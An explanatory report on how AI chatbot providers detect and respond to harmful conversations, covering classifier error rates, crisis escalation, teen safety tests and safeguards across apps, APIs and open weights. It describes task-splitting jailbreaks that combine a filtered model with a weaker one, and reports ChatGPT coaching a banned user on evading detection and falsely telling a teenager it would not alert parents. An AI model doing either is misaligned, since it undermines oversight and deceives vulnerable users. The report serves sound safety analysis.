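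Language also affects how often filters wrongly flag prompts. In the Polish comparison, the small Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 515 of 3,000 prompts, or about one in six. Filters can also hinder safety work. Górski and colleagues wanted a commercial language model to write short Polish examples for their self-harm classifier, but the provider's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests, so they had to assemble the examples from templates.

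### What an imperfect filter still achieves

A filter can reduce harm without stopping every attack. If each try takes ten minutes and has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 tries on average, or about 17 hours. Lowering the chance to 0.1% raises this to about 167 hours. Someone who wants a cruel joke is unlikely to spend a day on it. Anthropic's red-teamers, who were skilled and had a financial incentive, took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of its older filters.

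This deterrent is weakest against the people a provider fears most, who may be willing to spend weeks trying to get past a filter. But such people often need more than one answer, and weeks of failed attempts give the provider many chances to notice them. Filters also help users who never meant to get harmful text, since those users aren't trying to evade the filter.

Layering classifiers can solve much of the base-rate problem if they make different mistakes. In the example of a million conversations, the first classifier flags 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones for a second stage to check. If the second stage has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it flags 90 of the harmful conversations and only 25 of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 1.9% to 78%, but five more harmful conversations are missed. If the second stage instead flags 20% of those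 harmless conversations because it makes many of the same mistakes as the first, precision reaches only about 8%.

A second stage can also catch what the first one missed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) added a check to existing classifiers and, in the best of six tests, caught 81% of the unsafe items that the first classifier had let through. Such a check has to run on everything the first classifier approves, so it uses more computation than a cascade and can create new false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe and its text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them provides varied checks with less computation.

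### Evidence for a claim of safety

To learn how well a filter works in use, a provider has to examine real traffic, including conversations the filter didn't flag. Random sampling finds misses slowly. In the running example, only five of about 995,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers would read roughly 200,000 to find one. They can save work by reading a larger share of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and a small random share of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A miss with a very low score would still be hard to find.

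Labelling errors become a serious problem when harmful conversations are this rare. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful, a million conversations that include 100 harmful ones will produce about 1,000 false cases. Several people would have to check each case labelled harmful before anyone could use the count. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare events can greatly change its estimates, and that those estimates may change as its methods improve.

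Traffic changes, so measuring a classifier's accuracy once isn't enough. *Regime-Conditional Verification* simulated new kinds of harm appearing in traffic to test whether a monitoring system would raise an alarm. The system raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs with no new harm. The simulated harm grew to as much as 30% of traffic, but a threat that appears once in 10,000 conversations would be much harder to notice.

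Live traffic also can't show what a skilled attacker might do next month. For that, a provider needs outside testers who know how the defence works, can change their methods after each failure, and have enough time and money to keep going. For each kind of harm, they should report how many attempts they made, how many hours they spent and how useful the answers were. A success rate is almost impossible to interpret without the number of attempts.

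The hardest thing to measure is whether users are better off. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses to signs of suicide or self-harm by 65%. That figure is more relevant than a classifier's F1 score, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and did the measuring, and a response that meets the standard may not help the user. Finding out would require following consenting users to learn whether they contacted someone for help, came to harm, or stopped using the chatbot after a refusal. Those who stopped may have gone to a less careful chatbot, but the provider could tell from its own records only that they had left.

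## What happens after a conversation is flagged

Whether a flag protects anyone depends on what the provider does next. A system can miss a danger, or it can detect one and respond badly. A more accurate classifier helps only with the first problem.

### Ten possible responses

The table lists the main responses open to a provider, which can combine several of them.

| Response | When it helps | Main weakness |
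|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The answer itself would be dangerous | Offers nothing to a person in distress |
| Answer in part | A legitimate question includes a dangerous detail | The safe part may still help someone with a bad purpose |
| Stop mid-answer | The harm becomes clear only as the model writes | The user has already read the beginning |
| Pass the request to another model | A slower, more careful model would handle it better | Both models may make the same mistake |
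| End the conversation | The user keeps pushing for forbidden text | The user can start another chat, or may be in danger and alone |
| Show crisis resources | The user may be at risk and able to seek help | The user has to make the call |
| Send to human review | The meaning depends on context and the decision can wait | Takes time, and a stranger reads a private conversation |
| Ban the account | The misuse is deliberate and new accounts are hard to get | The provider loses sight of a person who may still be dangerous |
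| Tell a parent | A child is in danger and the parent can help | The parent may be part of the danger |
| Tell the police | Someone seems likely to hurt others soon | A mistake sends officers to an innocent person |

OpenAI also uses milder measures, such as warnings and limits on sharing, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. It considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's past behaviour.

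When a platform removes a post, other people can no longer see it, which is usually the purpose. A chat has no other readers. If the user wanted weapon instructions, ending the chat at least withholds them. If the user is thinking about suicide, ending the chat doesn't remove the danger and may leave them with nobody else to talk to at that hour. Similarly, banning someone who is planning an attack stops the model from helping but doesn't stop them from pursuing the plan.

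Some responses can also come too late to prevent harm. Mother Jones (2026) describes chat logs that the television station WCTV obtained from the account of the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Less than three minutes before the first victim was shot, ChatGPT told him how to make a shotgun ready to fire. No human reviewer could have stepped in that quickly, so only a refusal could have kept the answer from him. But he had also asked about the legal fates of school shooters, discussed suicidal thoughts and asked when the student union would be busiest. If a classifier had connected those conversations, reviewers might have had more time.

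### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for closer review.

If a user's offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, ban the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, using structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A case can meet that threshold even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts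 help with difficult cases.

When the risk is to the user, ChatGPT instead gives out local crisis numbers and encourages the person to contact a professional or someone they trust. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert doesn't include the conversation.

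The order of these steps is sensible, since a person reads the context before the company does anything drastic about violence. But the April post gives no figures for how many conversations reviewers read, how long they take or how often they make mistakes. The standard for calling the police also requires a threat to be both credible and imminent. A threat can be credible for months before it is imminent, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the post what it does in the meantime, apart from banning the account.

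### Two lawsuits over teenage suicides

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that his mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that ChatGPT knew he was "suicidal with a plan" and did nothing about it. This is the family's account, not a court's finding.

Her remark doesn't make clear which part of the system had recognised the danger. A chatbot can reply to a message about suicide without any classifier flagging it or any employee learning of it, because the model and the monitoring are separate. In the month of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged, without naming the case, that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and that the model's own safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If a classifier correctly flagged the danger and nobody responded,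 neither fault would explain it, because the failure would have been in the process after the flag.

A second family makes a similar allegation about a more recent version of ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on April 22, 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. OpenAI had introduced parental alerts by then, but they work only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, and its stated policy had been not to refer self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI could therefore have followed its own rules without alerting a parent whose account was not linked.

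### Testing the alerts to parents

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a group of settings for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses technology for children, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts and repeated its tests after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. The report rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

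To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four fictional teenagers (one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders) in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All the conversations included explicit disclosures, but none triggered an alert.

The longer tests produced four alerts to parents. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource. The parent received only two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a second account, 251 of which warranted a resource. The parent again received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject, but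 neither gave the time of the conversation.

After reviewing a draft, OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. It has since added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media checked its new accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's explanation could account for the missing alerts on some of the accounts but not on all of them. The report doesn't say how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, so it's unclear how much evidence remains. Alerts about eating disorders also began only on September 10, partway through testing. Even so, a three-hour delay that the help pages didn't mention is a problem for a parent who links an account because a child is already in trouble.

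Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. Its test can't establish this, because the accounts that produced alerts had longer histories but were also paid accounts and had sent far more prompts. A better test would send the same disclosure from old and new accounts of the same type, all linked for several days.

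The testers also examined what ChatGPT told the teenager. The table covers 201 prompts sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, all of which psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource.

| Share of responses that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
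| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The new settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two periods. But the results after the launch are a concern whatever the cause, since about a quarter of the responses gave no hotline, named professional or other medical resource. Among responses about suicide and self-harm, 12% gave none. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that didn't warrant one.

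ChatGPT was better at refusing harmful requests than at referring users to help. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and clinicians judged much of its advice to be sound. A test that counted only forbidden answers would therefore have given it a good score without detecting the missing hotline numbers.

ChatGPT's settings also didn't reliably change when it acknowledged a user's age in conversation. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teenage settings.

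In one of the tests, an alert might have been the wrong response. The suicidal character, aged 14, lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counts the missing alert as a failure, but a real girl in that position might be safer if the provider contacted a child protection service or a different relative. Automatic alerts go to whichever parent linked the account, even if that parent is abusive.

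### A ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and half-brother, five students and an educational assistant. OpenAI has confirmed that its systems detected her account the previous June and that it banned her without telling the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

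Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on that decision. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees examined the flagged messages. Some thought she might be a real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so. The company's leaders chose not to report it. A spokeswoman later said that a report would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

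The classifier had flagged the messages, and people had read them in context. The dispute is over what OpenAI should have done with that information.

The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised her on this account how to avoid being flagged again. The magazine also reported that she had used the banned account to discuss an attack on a well-known shopping mall.

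OpenAI has since changed its rules. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. She said the company can now refer users even if they don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

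Writing a rule that catches a case whose outcome is already known is easier than working out how many other accounts the rule would refer, and how many of those belong to people who would never hurt anyone. Canada's government asked OpenAI to review its earlier flags, and publishing the results would help answer those questions.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once removed guns from it, though not the ones she used in the attack. A report from OpenAI might have prompted a new investigation, or police might have added it to their existing records on her without taking further action.

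The provincial government and victims' families are suing OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed redactions of details such as instructions for making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she also set December 8 for filing the unsealed complaints and gave both sides more time to agree on redactions to the full logs. Her order doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

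The law on warnings is unsettled. In a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, wrote after Altman's apology that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities to dangerous behaviour. Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation in February, and a coroner's inquest into the Canadian shooting will examine the role of AI.

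### The cost of reporting more people

Looser criteria for referral will also catch more innocent people. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned of this in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He pointed to automated systems that reported parents for photographing their own children in the bath, and to no-fly lists that innocent people struggled to get off. Any system for detecting threats has to separate role-play and fantasy from serious intent, and will sometimes get this wrong. Leyton-Brown doesn't oppose monitoring, but he thinks society, not private companies, should set the rules.

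Threats are probably harder to report accurately than the images in his example. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Someone can check a reported image by looking at it, but a report about a possible shooting is a prediction based on what one person typed. Because planned attacks are much rarer than violent talk, even careful reviewers could refer mostly people who pose no danger.

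Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". He added that the police have often responded badly to the reports they receive. But he believes that AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm. His position places more emphasis on what the chatbot tells its users than on surveillance of them.

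A wrongful referral is also harder to correct than other mistakes, because OpenAI can't undo a police visit the way it can restore a banned account after an appeal. The visit may be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and OpenAI cites the distress it could cause as one reason for caution.

People may also become less candid if they expect what they confess to reach a parent or the police. If they leave something out, neither the model nor a classifier can respond to it. The size of this effect is unknown and hard to measure because the conversations never take place. Common Sense Media recorded ChatGPT telling a teenager that it wouldn't contact their parents, on an account where parental alerts were turned on. A false promise like that may keep a teenager talking, but it misleads them about who might find out.

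Legal privacy protection for these conversations is uncertain too. OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, supported keeping the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown the law applies to ChatGPT. Users may be wrong to assume that a chat has the same protection as an email.

A provider has options between doing nothing and calling the police, such as referring a flagged conversation to a threat assessment team. These teams include people trained in mental health and law enforcement, who gather information from families, schools and workplaces before deciding how to intervene. They could correct the main weakness of a provider's reviewers, who usually know only what the user typed. A health ethics researcher at Simon Fraser University wrote in The Tyee (2026) that OpenAI had made "a clinical-style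 risk assessment it was never equipped to make". Referral would still disclose private conversations, and it would work only in places that have such a team.

Users can also choose in advance whom a provider should contact. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted person to notify if the user might need support. This avoids much of the privacy problem because the user has agreed to it, and someone with an abusive parent or partner can name a friend instead. But it is much better suited to suicide risk than to planned violence, since a person preparing an attack has little reason to name someone who might stop it.

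## The same model in a chat app, through an API and as released weights

Alerting a trusted person works only if the provider knows who the user is. It may know this in its own chat app, but the same model can also run inside another company's product or, if the provider releases the weights, on a stranger's computer. A provider can therefore moderate its chat app more thoroughly than the model itself. Through an API, it can still check the text, but it knows much less about the person. Once it releases the weights, the only safeguard in the files is the model's training, which other people can undo.

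| Safeguard | Provider's chat app | Provider's API | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone removes them |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Yes, run by the provider, the developer or both | Only if the host adds them |
| Exchange classifier | Yes | Yes, run by either | Only if the host adds one |
| Probe | Yes | Yes, but only the provider can run it | Only if the host adds one |
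| Session history | Whole conversation | Whatever the developer sends | Host only |
| Account history | Yes | The developer's account, and sometimes its users | Host only |
| Age estimation | Yes | Mostly up to the developer | Host only |
| Human review | Yes | Only of messages the provider keeps | Host only |

The host is whoever runs the released model, whether a large company or one person with a powerful computer. A company that builds a chat app on a released model can use every safeguard in the table, but no host has to.

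"Yes" in the app column means only that the provider can use the safeguard. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens showed that safeguards in an app don't always work well.

An API model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can use every kind of classifier on it, including a probe. A developer using the API can't add a probe, but someone who hosts an open model can. The probe that Khatri and colleagues trained for a Llama model was less than 0.2% of the model's size and needed no separate graphics processor.

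Session history is less reliable through an API because the developer's software usually controls what is sent. To continue a conversation, the software typically resends the earlier messages with each new one. But if it leaves some out to save money, or uses the model only for a single step, such as translating one sentence, the provider's classifier receives only a fragment.

Account history is also harder to use through an API. In its own products, OpenAI can respond to a run of risky biology or cybersecurity requests by temporarily adding checks to everything sent from the account. Activity in Codex, its coding tool, can trigger these checks in ChatGPT too. But an API account belongs to a developer, and its history may combine requests from thousands of people using the developer's product.

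Some API customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their messages after processing them. Classifiers can still run while the model answers, but human reviewers can't read the conversation later.

### What the app's instructions add

A chat app also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures how much difference this makes. The company tested the same model through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai, its chat app, with a nearly final version of the app's prompt. It left its production classifiers out of both tests.

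| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled well | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety conversations handled well | 84% | 100% |
| Election conversations handled well | 90% | 88% |

The failure rate on single harmful requests fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, though the model also refused a few more harmless ones. The difference was largest in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The margins of error for those results are wide (14 percentage points for the API and 7 for the app), but the gap is too big for them to explain. The instructions made no clear difference to conversations about elections.

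Another Claude model played the user in the long conversations, so these rates may differ for real users. Anthropic also grades strictly. In one failure on the API, the model refused to name a drug dose but then described how to make an injection safer, advice that some health services would give.

Anthropic encourages developers to write similar instructions. The API column describes a product whose developer has added nothing. Much of the app's advantage in these tests comes from instructions that any careful developer could approximate, but knowledge of the user's age or past conversations is much harder to reproduce.

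### What developers have to do

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs its own classifiers for hazardous information on GPT-5 and later models in its API. It also offers a free moderation service that developers can apply to their own traffic.

OpenAI relies on safety identifiers to connect requests from the same person. The developer scrambles each user's username or email address into a string, so that OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is, and attaches it to that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead, which may change on the next visit.

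Developers have a reason to send user identifiers with their requests. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily cut off the user identified in those requests. Without identifiers, it may cut off the developer's whole organisation. A tutoring company with 10,000 students could lose access because of one student's activity.

OpenAI can also block an identifier over risky biology or chemistry requests, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. A student blocked by mistake would depend on the developer to find another solution. A user who deserved the block could return under a new identifier if the developer let them open a second account. OpenAI can't recognise the person on its own, so it asks developers to prevent this.

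The rules for products aimed at children leave more to the developer. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* says developers should add safeguards for minors and must obey child protection and privacy laws. Developers may use the API to process the personal data of children under 13 only with zero data retention. This protects a child's privacy, but it means OpenAI has no stored conversation to review if the child is in danger.

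Anthropic limits claude.ai to adults but allows business customers to serve minors if they follow additional safeguards. The company best placed to notice a child in trouble may therefore be a small developer with far fewer reviewers than Anthropic.

Guidance and free tools can help with this. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to give users a visible way to report harm and to send the reports to a monitored queue. LLMBase's *OpenAI Teen Safety Policies for GPT-OSS-Safeguard Released* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI also published teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open model that classifies content according to a written policy. Developers can adapt these policies instead of writing rules from scratch, but they still have to run the classifier and decide what happens after a flag.

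### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The two models have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for organisations Anthropic has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos was limited to certain US organisations at launch.

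For cybersecurity, Fable has a probe and a classifier modelled on the ones Anthropic built for weapons questions. If they flag a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack on a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no such results for Fable because Fable's classifiers consistently flagged these tests, so Opus 4.8 would have handled nearly all of them. The weights alone therefore don't determine what a user can get from the model.

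OpenAI made a similar distinction with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the model as the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government. For everyone else, the model refuses more requests, and OpenAI sets even stricter limits on accounts it considers higher risk.

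The same safeguard can work differently depending on how the model is accessed. Astra has a monitor that pauses a task if the model may be doing something it isn't authorised to do. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops because a person may not be watching.

Anyone reporting a safety test of a model therefore has to specify which deployment they tested. A result for claude.ai doesn't apply to a developer's app with no system prompt, and a result for Fable doesn't apply to Mythos.

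### What is left after the weights are public

Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone hosting an open model can leave the filters out, and further training can weaken or remove the model's refusals. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its open model can publish a safer version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

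In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused only a few of the cybersecurity tasks, and it complied with those when testers repeated the request.

The freedom that makes moderation of open-weight models voluntary also has benefits. A hospital could run a model on its own computers without sending patients' messages to another company. Researchers can study a model's internals, which allowed Khatri and colleagues to train their probe.

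### A lag of about four months

The closer open models come to closed ones in capability, the more their lack of enforceable filters matters. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The estimate used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points.

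Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the estimate. It came out on April 20, 2026, and scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scores 159.4.

The gap depends on what researchers measure. For cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosts that make them perform worse.

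Moderating closed models therefore delays harms that require a very capable model. Suppose a provider's newest model can find a kind of software flaw that no earlier model could. If the provider blocks attackers but lets trusted defenders use the model, software makers may have a few months to find and fix such flaws before an open model can find them too. A four-month lead is useful only if defenders act on it. The four-month figure is also an average for general ability, so it isn't a forecast of when an open model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

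For many other harms, the lag hardly matters, because open models have long been able to write threatening letters or encourage someone's despair.

Attackers can also combine a stronger, filtered model with a weaker one, as Glukhov and colleagues did. The weaker one could be an open model with no filter. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards with more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results without Fable, which would mean that Fable contributed little. But the tests targeted publicly documented flaws, and combining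 models this way might help attackers more on a harder task.

### A teenager's message and a chemistry question

If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT, "Everyone would be better off without me," the model can give a crisis number and draw on safety notes from earlier chats, and a parent with a linked account may get an alert. Each step can fail, but the provider has some way to bring in another person.

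If the teenager writes the same message in a homework app that uses the model through an API, the model may still answer well, especially if the developer has written good instructions. But the provider may have only a scrambled identifier for the user, with no age or parent's contact details. Only the developer can alert someone, and it may never have planned for such a message.

If the teenager uses an open model on a home computer, the reply depends entirely on the model's training and whatever instructions came with the software. The reply could still be kind and include a crisis number, but if it's a bad one, no one else will know.

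In the second request, a user asks which common pesticides are most poisonous to people, and why. A farmer, a worried parent, a chemistry student or a poisoner might ask this. OpenAI calls such questions dual-use and says models trained only to comply or refuse handle them badly. A better answer would explain safe storage and the signs of poisoning without helping anyone plan a dose.

In the app, the provider can also check whether the account has asked about a particular person's drinking habits. Through an API, it can run the same classifiers on the question and answer but may not see the user's earlier questions. The developer's instructions might say that the product serves farmers, which makes an innocent purpose more likely, although the provider can't easily verify that claim. With open weights, nobody has to check anything, but a general answer adds little to what a safety manual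 contains.

Moving from the app to the API weakens protection less for the chemistry question than for the teenager's message. The chemistry question is dangerous mainly because of what the answer contains, and the provider can still read the answer. The teenager is at risk outside the conversation. A classifier can detect the message on either route, but when it comes through the API, the provider has almost no way to reach the person who wrote it.

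### Whether free weights make moderation pointless

If determined attackers can download a model without filters, strict moderation of an app might seem only to inconvenience honest users. Price isn't much of an obstacle to switching. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek made less progress.

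The main reply is that most people use the apps. Gao and colleagues note that web-based tools are widely used regardless of technical skill, unlike APIs and models that people run themselves. They don't give usage figures, and there is no direct count of how many people at risk use each route. But a person in distress is likely to turn to the chatbot they already have, and the model's developer doesn't protect that person by pointing out that a less careful model exists.

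Even people who mean harm don't always leave a provider that bans them. After OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, she opened a second ChatGPT account. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that a provider may still be able to moderate someone it has banned.

The objection is much stronger for skilled attackers and for forbidden text that open models already write well. Blocking such text in the app hinders honest users as much as before, but delays an attacker only by the few minutes it takes to find another model. A provider should therefore reconsider its strictest filters as open models catch up. This reasoning doesn't apply to a suicidal user, because the app's safeguards protect that user even if other people can download a model without them.
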